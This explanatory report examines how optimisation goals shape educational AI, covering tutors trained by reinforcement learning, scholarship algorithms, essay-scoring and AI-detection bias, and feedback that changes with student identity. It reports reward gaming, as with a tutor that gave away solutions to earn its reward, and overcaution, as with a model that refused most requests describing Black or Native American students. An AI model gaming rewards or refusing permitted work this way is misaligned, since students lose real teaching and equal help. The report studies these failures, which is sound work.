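In one hypothetical conversation, the tutor reveals the answer and the student then gets 8 out of 10 attempts right. In another, the tutor only asks questions and the student gets 5 out of 10 right. With λ at zero, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, so training favours revealing the answer. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.3 and 0.5, so training favours asking questions, as it does whenever λ is above 0.3. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how many correct answers to give up for good teaching.

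The researchers tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems.

| | Rise in share of problems solved (points) | Conversations that gave the solution away (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave the solution away in nine out of ten conversations. A moderate penalty prevented most of these giveaways and kept most of the improvement in problem solving. The penalty is an imprecise control, since tutors trained with penalties of 1 and 1.25 gave away more solutions than the one trained with 0.75. LearnLM 2.0, a model Google built for teaching, gave the solution away in only 0.9% of conversations, but it raised the share of problems solved by just 4.3 percentage points. Testing alone can't determine which of these tutors is best, because that depends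 on how much weight is given to withholding solutions and how much to improving problem solving.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe their rewards as mirroring real long-term learning, which seems too strong. The simulated student attempts the same problem straight away, while it can still read the conversation, so a high score may only mean that the conversation contained enough clues. Nothing in the reward measures whether a child could solve a similar problem next week. The checks equate good teaching with questions and hints, so the tutor loses reward for a complete worked example even when a beginner would learn most from one. Rewards for teaching can also widen or narrow the differences in how a model treats groups of students. Their approach still has a better goal than approval, but a school should want to see results from an exam like the one in Turkey before relying on it.

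### Scholarships that maximise revenue

Universities also use optimisation before students arrive. Engler (2021) reports in *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education* that more than 75% of US colleges used data analytics for enrolment. Brookings, the think tank that published the full paper, said that at least 700 institutions had enrolment algorithms. These systems first predict how likely each applicant is to enrol, then help decide which scholarship offers would persuade more applicants to come.

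Suppose a college charges $30,000 a year and has $20,000 left to offer in scholarships. Dan comes from a poor family. His chance of enrolling is 10% without a scholarship and 50% with $20,000. Priya's parents can afford the fees but are comparing several colleges. Her chance is 20% without a scholarship and 40% with $5,000, and three other applicants are just like her. The college can offer Dan $20,000 or offer Priya and the other three $5,000 each.

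| | One offer of $20,000 to Dan | Four offers of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected extra students | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Expected extra fees, after scholarships | $2,000 | $16,000 |
| Expected scholarship money for poor students | $10,000 | $0 |

For example, the expected revenue from Priya is $6,000 without a scholarship (a 20% chance of $30,000) and $10,000 with one (a 40% chance of $25,000). A system that maximises revenue or enrolment makes the four offers, while one that maximises help for poor students chooses Dan. The predictions are the same in each case and could all be perfectly accurate.

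These systems seem to meet the goals set for them. Government Technology mentions a 2019 study of one unnamed university, where using algorithms to distribute financial aid raised the enrolment rate of admitted out-of-state students by over 23 percent. NASFAA's *Enrollment Management Algorithms Could Worsen Higher Ed Crises* reports Engler's concern that the most profitable scholarship may not be the one that best helps a student succeed. If $5,000 is just enough to get Dan to enrol, he may run out of money in his second year. If he does, the enrolment system still counts him as a success, but his record trains the college's dropout model to rate low-income students as high risk.

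Engler says only that this *may* be happening, and a higher enrolment rate at one university doesn't show that poorer students lost out. Many colleges also have good reasons to care about revenue. The Regulatory Review notes that those without large endowments are under great pressure to enrol enough students to cover their costs. Weiner argues in *Algorithms Are People Too* that critics shouldn't blame algorithms while ignoring the shortage of money that makes such choices necessary. He is right that a college must stay solvent to help anyone. But it could set a minimum revenue target and give anything above that to students in need. Maximising revenue goes further than solvency requires, so the college has to defend that choice separately.

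### Campbell's law and measured education

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples came from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where schools brought in contractors with teaching machines and paid them according to pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test, so scores went up but were no longer evidence of what the pupils knew.

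Optimisation can have the same effect without anyone acting dishonestly. The tutor that gave away nine solutions out of ten did so because this was the easiest way to earn its reward. Tschiatschek and colleagues describe a simulated tutor that chose exercises to raise the predicted chance of correct answers across all skills. The prediction rose in most runs, but students learned only 8% to 10% of the skills, because the tutor kept setting exercises on the same skill. The underlying model had learned that students improve over time, but not what made them improve.

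Campbell still thought test scores could be useful indicators when teachers were aiming at general competence. The trial in Turkey supports him, because its exam showed harm that was not visible in practice scores. This was partly because nobody had trained the chat tool to raise scores on that exam. A developer who used the same exam as a training reward would need a different one to check the result.

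Gert Biesta, a Dutch philosopher of education, asks whether schools measure what they value or have come to value what they can measure. In his view, schools learn little from hearing that a method is "effective" unless they know what it is effective for. He thinks education should give people knowledge and skills, bring them into a society and its traditions, and help them think and act for themselves. Tests mostly cover the knowledge and skills.

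Nearly all the trials described above used scores or grades to judge AI. In the Maryland trial, students who used the assistant were more likely than nonusers in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions about the course. A researcher who cares only about grades will treat this as a possible cause of lower grades. For Biesta, talking to teachers and other students is part of an education, so losing it would matter even if grades went up.

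This criticism is persuasive about what the trials leave out, and Biesta gives schools a reason to look beyond scores. But schools still have to decide for themselves how much to give up in scores for the sake of conversation or independence, and a student who can't do basic maths also has fewer choices in life.

### Why no goal is neutral

Companies sometimes describe a tutor as a neutral tool that just helps students learn. The argument against this is short.

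1. Software that chooses between actions needs some way of ranking their results.
2. Any ranking gives weight to some differences between results and ignores others.
3. Data can show what each action leads to, but not which differences ought to matter.
4. So every optimisation goal includes a value assumption.

A builder who includes several aims must still decide how much each one matters. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues combined two aims and needed a weight, λ, to balance them. A third aim would require another weight. Letting students set the goal themselves also involves a value judgement, because it assumes that a fourteen-year-old's preference should outweigh a teacher's judgement, and most students will probably keep the default setting.

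Showing that an optimisation goal isn't neutral is not an objection to it, because some value assumptions are undisputed, such as that children should learn to add. But a company can't defend a goal that isn't neutral by calling it objective, and has to give reasons for choosing it.

### Teachers and exams have narrow goals too

A defender of these systems could reply that schools pursued narrow goals long before they had AI. Teachers drill classes for exams, exams test what is easy to mark, and universities already gave discounts to attract wealthy students when staff still did the calculations by hand. In the Tennessee trial, students without Khanmigo often used worksheets or other practice software with much the same aim.

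This is a good reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal teacher, but it doesn't justify a particular goal, since a goal can be bad even if teachers have long pursued it. Software with a narrow goal also differs in practice from a teacher with the same goal. A teacher who wants good exam results can still notice that Owen is guessing and ask him to explain his answer, while knowledge tracing has only his right and wrong answers. Teachers also make different mistakes from one another, so next year's teacher may catch what this year's missed. A program with one threshold for half a million students repeats the same mistake for all of them, though its makers can also correct it for everyone at once.

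Software's priorities could be easier to inspect than a teacher's. A company could publish its mastery threshold or its value of λ, but nobody can look up how much weight a teacher gives to curiosity or neat handwriting. Exam boards already publish syllabuses and past papers, which lets parents and teachers argue about what earns marks. It seems reasonable to expect at least as much openness from a tutoring company.

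How much a narrow goal matters also depends on what the software replaces. If a school replaces 30 minutes of worksheets with tutoring software, it probably loses little, because the worksheets served the same goal. If the software replaces a class discussion, the school loses an activity that served purposes outside the software's goal.

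## Standard English as the assumed norm in essay scoring and AI-text detection

Developers usually train an essay scorer to match the marks that human raters gave to earlier essays, so what those raters valued, including their idea of correct English, becomes the standard for later students. *Standard English* is the variety that schools, publishers and employers expect. *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* treats "standard" as something readers perceive in a text, and notes that academic English isn't really anyone's native language. But some students grow up much closer to it than others. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) calls the US standard White Mainstream English, because people often treat white Americans' usage as neutral.

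### How a scorer learns its standard

Older scorers measure features of a text and combine them into a score. The US testing organisation ETS developed one called e-rater, with features for grammar, word usage, spelling, style, organisation and development. Zhang (2013) warns in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* that systems that learn from human-scored essays can inherit the raters' biases. If raters took half a point off for a dialect verb form, a scorer trained on their marks will tend to do the same.

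A scorer can also add errors of its own, because it relies on features that tend to accompany good writing. Suppose longer essays usually get higher marks, and a simple scorer has learned this formula for a scale of 1 to 6:

score = 1.5 + 0.6 × (hundreds of words) − 0.05 × (language errors)

Tom writes an essay of 450 words with 4 errors. Mei, working in her second language, writes 350 words with 12 errors. A human rater finds their arguments equally good and gives both a 4, but the scoring formula gives Tom 4.0 and Mei 3.0. Errors account for 0.4 of the difference and length for 0.6, although nobody meant to penalise Mei for being brief.

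Zhang describes an experiment in which people tried to fool an early version of e-rater. E-rater gave the highest possible score to an essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human raters gave it the lowest. ETS fixed that fault, but Zhang thought that sophisticated words and memorised passages could still raise a score. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features. A rater might refuse to give any off-topic essay a high mark, whereas in a weighted sum good vocabulary can make up for being off topic.

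Large language models can score essays from a marking guide alone or after further training on marked essays. They don't necessarily share the older systems' tendency to favour long essays. In *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, GPT-4 ranked students' answers as reliably as trained examiners did and showed no bias towards long ones. The evidence was less clear when it awarded points.

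### Agreement on average

If 80 students write an essay in their first language and 20 in their second, human and machine scores can have the same average across all 100 students and still differ for the second-language writers.

| | First-language writers | Second-language writers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.76 |
| Average machine score | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.76 |

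A company could truthfully report that its scores match human scores on average, even though the machine widened the gap between the groups from 0.2 points to 0.7.

Comparing group averages can mislead too. If a machine rarely gives anyone a top mark, a group with many excellent writers will be marked down more on average, even if it gives equally good essays the same score. Researchers therefore also compare students who received the same human score. This comparison assumes that the human scores are fair.

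### Machine and human scores by group

e-rater's errors sometimes favoured second-language writers. The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, describes a 2012 study of TOEFL, ETS's test of English as a foreign language. e-rater tended to give students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did. Some may have memorised well-structured paragraphs that humans recognised as off-topic. Ramineni and Williamson examined similar differences between demographic groups on the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. ETS was using e-rater there only to check human scores, which kept the differences from harming anyone's result.

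In 2024 the ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. According to The Hechinger Report, the model gave an average of 2.8 on a six-point scale, while human raters gave 3.7. The gap was about 1.1 points for Asian American students (3.2 against 4.3) and about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Johnson and Zhang don't know why it was larger for Asian American students. These students had the highest human scores, and GPT-4o gave only three 6s where human raters gave 732, so the scarcity of top scores may explain some of the difference. The result is weak evidence about second-language writing, because many Asian Americans speak English as their first language.

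Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, gave three language models five marked examples each, whereas Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o none. They compared the models with PEG, an older type of scorer that uses more than 800 linguistic features, on 541 essays by US third- and fourth-graders, about 40% of whom were English learners. The table shows agreement with a human rater on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Large disagreements count for more than small ones.

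| | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

All four systems agreed less with the human rater on essays by English learners. This doesn't mean they marked those students down, since scores that are too high also reduce agreement. After Huang and Wilson controlled for the human score, being an English learner explained an additional 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the language models' errors. Huang and Wilson call these disparities persistent, which is fair, but the disparities are also small.

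*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent test comparing scores by first language. It covers 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006–07, with 1,100 from each of 11 language groups. Gayed scored them with Gemma 3, an open Google model that he had trained on 480 other essays. ETS had published only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so he compared the model's scores within each band. On a five-point scale, essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Among essays that ETS had rated high, the model rated 48% of those by Japanese speakers medium, compared with 14% of those by German speakers.

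Gayed suggests that the model may be responding to features of a first language that have little to do with quality, or that the European writers may really have been nearer the top of each band. The second explanation probably accounts for part of the gap. ETS rated 43% of the European-language essays high and 22% of the East Asian ones, and a group with more essays in the top band will usually have more near the top of it. Having human raters re-mark the essays on the full scale would show how much of the gap remains. Gayed ruled out the number of training essays from each group as a cause. Korean speakers had written 56 of them and Spanish speakers 52, but the model scored Korean speakers lower than average within their bands and Spanish speakers higher.

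Language can also affect scores in subjects that aren't meant to test it. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained automated scorers on short answers to five questions from California's eighth-grade science test. They used an older language model and only about 1,400 answers per question, very few of them top-scoring answers by English learners. English learners already received top marks less often than other students, and the scorers widened that gap by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. The gap can grow when a scorer wrongly gives top marks to more of the other students' answers or wrongly denies them to more of the English learners' answers.

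### How language models judge dialect

African American English has its own grammatical rules, and a scorer that applies only the rules of standard English may count its forms as errors. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), language models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence. Tweets in African American English got the lowest rating for sophistication 2,576 more times than tweets in standard American English.

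*Rejected Dialects* examines biases against African American English in reward models, which supply the reward in reinforcement learning. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) tests paired texts in African American English and Standard English and concludes that bias persists throughout a language model's development. If so, a developer who adjusts only the final scoring step may leave much of the bias in place. However, ratings of tweets are only indirect evidence of how a model would mark a Black student's essay.

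### When a mark should depend on language

A score has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A course in academic English can fairly take marks off for a missing plural, because it is assessing command of that variety. Its scores could still lack construct validity if the scorer rewarded length or penalised phrasing that is correct but unusual among native speakers.

A history essay graded for argument is a harder case. "The treaty don't explain why the war start again" makes the same historical point as the standard English version. If the two nonstandard verb forms lower the grade, the grade partly measures the student's use of standard English.

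In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) estimate how much style contributes to the gap in writing scores between richer and poorer US students. They used a language model to rewrite each persuasive essay several times, changing the wording but keeping the argument, then predicted how human raters would score the new versions. The gap was 0.67 points on a six-point scale. They attribute about 0.46 points to content, 0.17 to style and 0.03 to differences in how raters scored the two groups. Style accounted for about 25% of the gap in grade 6 and over 40% in grade 11.

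If those essays had been meant to test argument alone, roughly a quarter of the gap would have been irrelevant to the skill being tested. The estimate assumes that content and style contribute separately to a score, which is only partly true. For example, changing "because" to "although" changes the argument as well as the wording.

Telling a language model to ignore style when grading doesn't reliably work. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) used 180 answers in maths, programming and essay writing, adding grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing without changing the content. Both models tested scored the altered essays lower, by 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations, despite instructions meant to prevent this. The largest figure may reflect how little the original scores varied more than how many marks a student would lose.

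A history teacher could object that all teachers share responsibility for students' writing, and that universities and employers will judge these students by their English. These are good reasons to correct the verbs, but weaker reasons to lower the history mark without saying so, since the student then can't tell whether to work on evidence or grammar. It seems fairer to let language affect a history mark only where it obscures the argument, unless the marking guide gives separate credit for expression and the course has taught it.

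AI writing tools complicate this further because they can correct both verbs in a second. In *AI-assisted Writing*, Hao (2026) asks which writing skills a test should value once people routinely use them. Polishing alone wouldn't make scores equal. When Kunievsky and Pertusi had a language model rewrite poorer students' essays, the predicted scores rose, but a substantial gap remained.

### Tired raters and consistent machines

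Defenders of automated scoring argue that human raters get tired, vary in strictness and hold stereotypes, while software applies the same criteria to every essay. Zhang makes this case and adds that one good feature of an essay can influence how a rater judges the rest. Raters can also change how they apply the criteria over time. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) call this rater drift in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*. Testing programmes try to limit it with regular calibration. In Huang and Wilson's study, two trained raters gave the same total, on a scale from 6 to 30, to only 28% of the 57 essays they both marked. Their scores still matched each other more often than any machine's scores matched the first rater's.

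The claim that software is consistent is true of e-rater, which gives the same essay the same score every time, but less true of chatbots. Gayed cites research in which GPT-3 scored the same TOEFL essays repeatedly, and the agreement between its scores was only 0.68 on the scale in the table above. In another study he cites, GPT-4's scores later matched human scores less well, possibly because of updates to the model. A school can avoid both problems by keeping one version of a model and turning off its random variation, as Gayed did.

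A perfectly consistent scorer can still be unfair. Suppose a tired rater's marks are typically off by 0.6 points in a random direction, while a machine always takes 0.4 points off essays by second-language writers. On a single essay, the rater's error will often be larger. Over nine essays, the rater's typical error in a student's average falls to 0.6 / √9, or 0.2 points, but the machine's error is still 0.4. The rater's random errors also don't favour first- or second-language writers as a group, whereas the machine's error lowers every second-language writer's average.

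Human raters can also be systematically biased, and a machine trained on their scores may repeat that bias more consistently than they do. Software's consistency is a good reason to use it as a check on human raters, as ETS did on the GRE, but doesn't justify using it alone. In 2013, Zhang thought the technology wasn't mature enough to be the only rater in high-stakes tests.

### Why detectors can flag second-language writers

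Plain, common wording may lower a student's essay score, and it can also make software conclude that the student didn't write the essay. Many AI-text detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of words, and each p is the probability the model assigned to a word after reading the ones before it. If the four words of "The results are important" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their perplexity is 2.8. If those of "The upshot is momentous" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.02, their perplexity is 8.0. Language models tend to produce likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. But students with a limited English vocabulary also rely on common words, as do writers in formulaic genres. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*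 (2025) cites a study in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives.

The best-known evidence is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reproduces. They ran seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays and a set of essays by US eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but classified almost all of the US essays correctly. Because the two sets differed in more than the writers' first language, Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the vocabulary. The detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their word choices sound more native, and more US essays after it simplified theirs. This is good evidence that vocabulary affected the results of those seven detectors.

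Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, responded that its own tool showed a significant difference only for texts shorter than its suggested minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin has a commercial interest in that result, but short texts do give any detector less evidence.

A much larger test shows that detectors vary widely. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each before and after editing by a native speaker. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The table gives the percentage flagged by five of the 13 detectors, using only manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as human-written.

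| Detector | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| MAGE | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 |

MAGE flagged fewer manuscripts once the English was more native-like, which fits the pattern that Liang and colleagues found. Fast-DetectGPT flagged more. Binoculars flagged almost nothing, so detectors don't inevitably flag second-language writers' work, though a detector that rarely flags anything may also miss AI text. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't measure a gap between the two groups. It also tested publicly available detectors with their standard settings, so the figures may not apply to the products that schools buy.

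*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* compares native and non-native authors, using research abstracts that a language model had improved. GPTZero gave the non-native authors' abstracts a higher average probability of being AI-generated, 45% against 31%, while ZeroGPT and DetectGPT gave them a slightly lower average than the native authors' abstracts. Scores varied so much within each group that these differences could be due to chance.

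Second-language writers may now face a greater risk of being flagged by AI detectors when they use AI to correct their English. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes a test on letters to a dermatology journal. After AI had polished the letters for readability, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, whatever the authors' language background. The study had used US affiliation to identify native speakers, and *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) objects that many authors at US institutions grew up speaking another language. Even if detectors treat polished text from both groups alike, students less confident in English have more reason to polish theirs. Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on whether the school allows AI help with wording. The detector's score also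 can't show whether the student came up with the argument.

A wrongly flagged student also has little evidence to dispute. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that a plagiarism checker can show the passage a student is suspected of copying, but an AI detector cannot provide such evidence.

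## How language models teach differently by student identity

Language models may mark a student down for a dialect verb, and they also react to descriptions of the student. If a teacher submits the same essay twice and mentions only the second time that the writer is an English learner, the comments tend to change.

### Why a description changes the feedback

The probability a language model gives each possible next word depends on everything in the prompt. Suppose a model starts 20% of its comments on an essay with "Consider", which usually leads to a suggestion about the argument, and 5% with "Remember", which usually leads to a rule about capital letters. Writing about English learners contains a lot of grammar rules, so a model trained on it might start 12% of comments with "Consider" and 10% with "Remember" when the prompt includes "English learner", even if nobody programmed it to.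 A teacher can decide that a Spanish-sounding name has nothing to do with an essay, but a model treats everything in the prompt as relevant, according to Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*.

Models can infer some of a student's identity from a name or from the writing itself, even if the teacher doesn't mention it. The Hechinger Report points out that software connected to a school's records may give the model more information about the student than a teacher would choose to.

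### The same essays with different descriptions

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) to act as an English teacher and write comments on 600 persuasive essays by US eighth-graders to help the students revise. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half were about whether aliens made a landform on Mars. The researchers then repeated the request 12 times for each essay, each time adding one sentence about the student's race, gender, achievement, motivation, disability or status as an English learner. This is a counterfactual audit, a test that changes only the student's stated or implied identity and compares the results.

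The researchers compared how often each word appeared under contrasting descriptions, such as Black and white, to see how the comments changed. If "grammar" makes up 10 of every 1,000 words in one set of comments and 5 of every 1,000 in the other, its odds are about twice as high in the first. English learners and students with learning disabilities had no contrasting description, so the researchers compared comments for these students with comments on undescribed students. For each description, they kept the 20 most distinctive words, then measured what share of the words in the comments came from that list, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic.

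| Description added | Share without it (%) | Share with it (%) | Some of the listed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | 10.6 | 13.0 | spelling, error, unclear |
| English learner | 4.9 | 8.7 | verb, tense, vocabulary |
| Learning disability | 3.3 | 6.6 | easier, shorter, let's |
| Unmotivated | 5.8 | 10.1 | great, love, try |
| Black | 1.0 | 2.9 | powerful, systemic, experience |
| Hispanic | 1.7 | 3.7 | family, cultural, English |
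| Asian | 2.4 | 3.9 | respect, academic, mindful |
| Female | 6.1 | 6.7 | love, empathy, wonderful |

For English learners, the share of words from that group's list rose by 78%, while "evidence", "argument", "reasoning" and "counterargument" became less common. For Black students, the share from their list rose by 180%, from about one word in a hundred to about three. Comments on their essays also had more praise and fewer words such as "claim", "evidence" and "unclear". Describing the student as white raised the share of words from the list for Black students by about a third, so mentioning any race seems to make the models write more about identity.

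Tan and colleagues conclude that the models assumed limited English in Black, Hispanic and Asian students and in English learners. Their word lists don't support this for Black students, because the models' comments for them contained "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" less often than the comments for white students. The lists fit their other conclusion better, that the models praised Black students more and criticised them less.

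The percentages are a poor guide to how much the feedback changed overall, because the researchers chose words that differed. The lists for race and gender also depended heavily on the essay topic. Only 24% to 38% of their words were the same for both topics, compared with 63% to 72% for learning needs and motivation, though many of the other words were near-synonyms. No student revised an essay using these comments, so the study can't show who would have learned less. The risk is still plausible, since a student whose comments are all about apostrophes won't find out that the argument lacks evidence.

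Few teachers would type a student's race into a prompt, but many might include a name. When names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily replaced descriptions, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Responses to prompts with Black names contained slightly more words from the list associated with Black students. Responses to prompts with the names of girls or nonwhite students contained modestly more of the words associated with learning disabilities and low motivation.

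### Differences over a whole tutoring conversation

Word counts can miss a tutor's smaller decisions, such as whether to point out a mistake or give away a step. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested these decisions in five AI tutors: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, TutorRL-7B, DeepSeek-R1-70B and GPT-5-mini. Each tutor worked through maths, physics and chemistry questions with a simulated student, played by another copy of Llama 3.1 8B told to act struggling and unmotivated. The tutors' prompts differed only in one detail about the student's gender, family income, first language or immigration background.

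Another language model judged every tutor turn on five measures: whether the tutor dealt with the student's mistake, gave away part of the answer, set a manageable next step, left the student something specific to do, and softened its correction. Three people also labelled 180 turns, and the model's agreement with their labels ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

For each question, the researchers compared the conversations under two descriptions and ranked the differences by size. The gap is

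r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

where W⁺ is the sum of the ranks for questions on which the first description scored higher, and W⁻ is the sum for questions on which the second did. Suppose four questions show a difference, and native English speakers score higher on those ranked 1, 3 and 4. Then W⁺ is 8, W⁻ is 2 and r is 0.6. An r of 0 means that neither group scored consistently higher. The researchers treat anything above 0.10 in either direction as meaningful. The measure shows how consistently the scores favoured one description, but not how much better the teaching was.

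The largest gap, averaged over the five measures, was 0.281, for first language in physics with DeepSeek-R1-70B. The same tutor had a gap of 0.216 for immigration background in physics, and GPT-5-mini had one of 0.206 for first language. Averaged over all the tutors and subjects, the gap was 0.12 for first language, 0.10 for both income and immigration background, and 0.08 for gender. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration cause larger gaps than gender and income. The largest gaps support this, but in the overall averages only first language stands out, and only slightly.

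These averages also don't show which group got the better teaching. In physics, DeepSeek-R1-70B set manageable next steps more often for one language group than for the other, but addressed that group's mistakes less often. In chemistry, it set such steps less often for that same group. Of the 75 gaps by first language (five tutors, three subjects and five measures), 21 were too large to attribute to chance, when chance alone would produce about four. This is good evidence that the tutors react to the student's description, but much weaker evidence that any one group is always worse off.

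Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues made the tutor TutorRL-7B by training Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded good teaching. Comparing the two models therefore shows how this training affected the gaps. The table gives the average gap over the five measures before and after this training.

| | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 0.069 → 0.144 | 0.081 → 0.137 | 0.114 → 0.177 |
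| Immigration background | 0.140 → 0.052 | 0.096 → 0.048 | 0.080 → 0.069 |
| Family income | 0.105 → 0.087 | 0.156 → 0.104 | 0.159 → 0.044 |
| Gender | 0.060 → 0.101 | 0.187 → 0.142 | 0.113 → 0.036 |

After training, the gaps for immigration background and income fell in all three subjects, but the gap for first language rose in all three. The changes also differed between teaching measures. In physics, the average gap in how gently the tutor corrected mistakes fell from 0.294 to 0.163, while the gap in whether it addressed them rose from 0.150 to 0.212. Zhao and colleagues say that the training redistributed bias rather than removing it. This seems right, although the overall average fell from 0.113 to 0.095. The reward did not penalise unequal treatment, so there was no particular reason for every gap to shrink.

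Names had a stronger effect here than in the essay study. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest gaps of any tutor when the prompt described the student directly, but in physics its gap reached 0.205 between names that differed in both gender and ethnicity. The test used only four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), one for each combination of gender and ethnicity, so it can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of a particular name.

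Using a simulated student ensures that differences come from the tutor, and it avoids exposing children to teaching that may be biased. But simulated students make different mistakes from real ones, and they give up and ask for help at different points. This one also had the same instructions whichever first language it was labelled with. A real student who was new to English might misread the question or answer in short fragments, and a tutor that simplified its wording would be responding to those difficulties. The benchmark measures how tutors respond to a label that the student's messages don't support, so its results may not apply to conversations in which the messages match the label.

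### Simpler explanations for poorer students

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested how nine models adjust the difficulty of an explanation to the student. Using 27 descriptions of students, they asked the models to pick from explanations at several levels of difficulty or to write a new one. Income and disability made the most difference, and sex and race the least. When explaining exchange rates, GPT-4o gave a low-income student an example about swapping apples for oranges and assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business.

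The models didn't always follow the stereotype, and sometimes chose harder texts for disabled students than for others. Weissburg and colleagues count this as harmful too, because an explanation can be too hard as well as too easy. Safeguards against prejudice also led to unequal treatment. When asked to choose a text, Llama 3.1 405B refused more than 90% of requests that described the student as Black or Native American, but fewer than 20% of those with any other description.

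In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested four models with Indian and American student profiles that each combined several characteristics. Explanations for the most and least privileged profiles differed by up to 2.55 US grade levels. Among the Indian profiles, whether the student had been taught in English had the largest single effect. At the elite Indian Institutes of Technology, low-income students and students from oppressed castes got explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than their privileged classmates, even though admission to such a college is much better evidence of ability than income or caste.

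Both studies measured the difficulty of written explanations with readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length. A clear explanation of a hard idea can therefore get a low grade level. The figures show that the models changed their language, but not necessarily that they taught easier mathematics. A student taught in Hindi may need shorter sentences, but the models' only evidence of that was the profile.

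### Gender in the essay and in the prompt

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models on 600 essays, separating the gender of the student from the gender of the people in the essay. When they changed male words in an essay to female ones, such as "he" to "she", the feedback from all six models shifted in meaning by more than chance would explain. Changing female words to male ones had no clear effect. Some of the shift may come from comments that repeat the altered words, but then the reverse change should also have had an effect, and the researchers don't explain why it didn't.

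Stating the student's gender through a name, pronouns and a single-sex school affected only GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. The practical difference in teaching looks small. In a sample of GPT-4o mini's feedback, phrases that left the decision to the student, such as "you could", occurred 28 times per 100 words for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for students whose gender was not stated.

### Tests of newer models

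Most of the models in these studies are small or old, and schools can now use much stronger ones. Sparks notes that the essay study left out models that were available in June 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8. Tan and colleagues expect the problem to persist even as models become larger and better designed. The evidence so far is mixed. In the gender study, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no detectable reaction to the student's stated gender, and GPT-5 mini reacted less than GPT-4o mini. But in the tutoring study, GPT-5 mini had larger gaps on average than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

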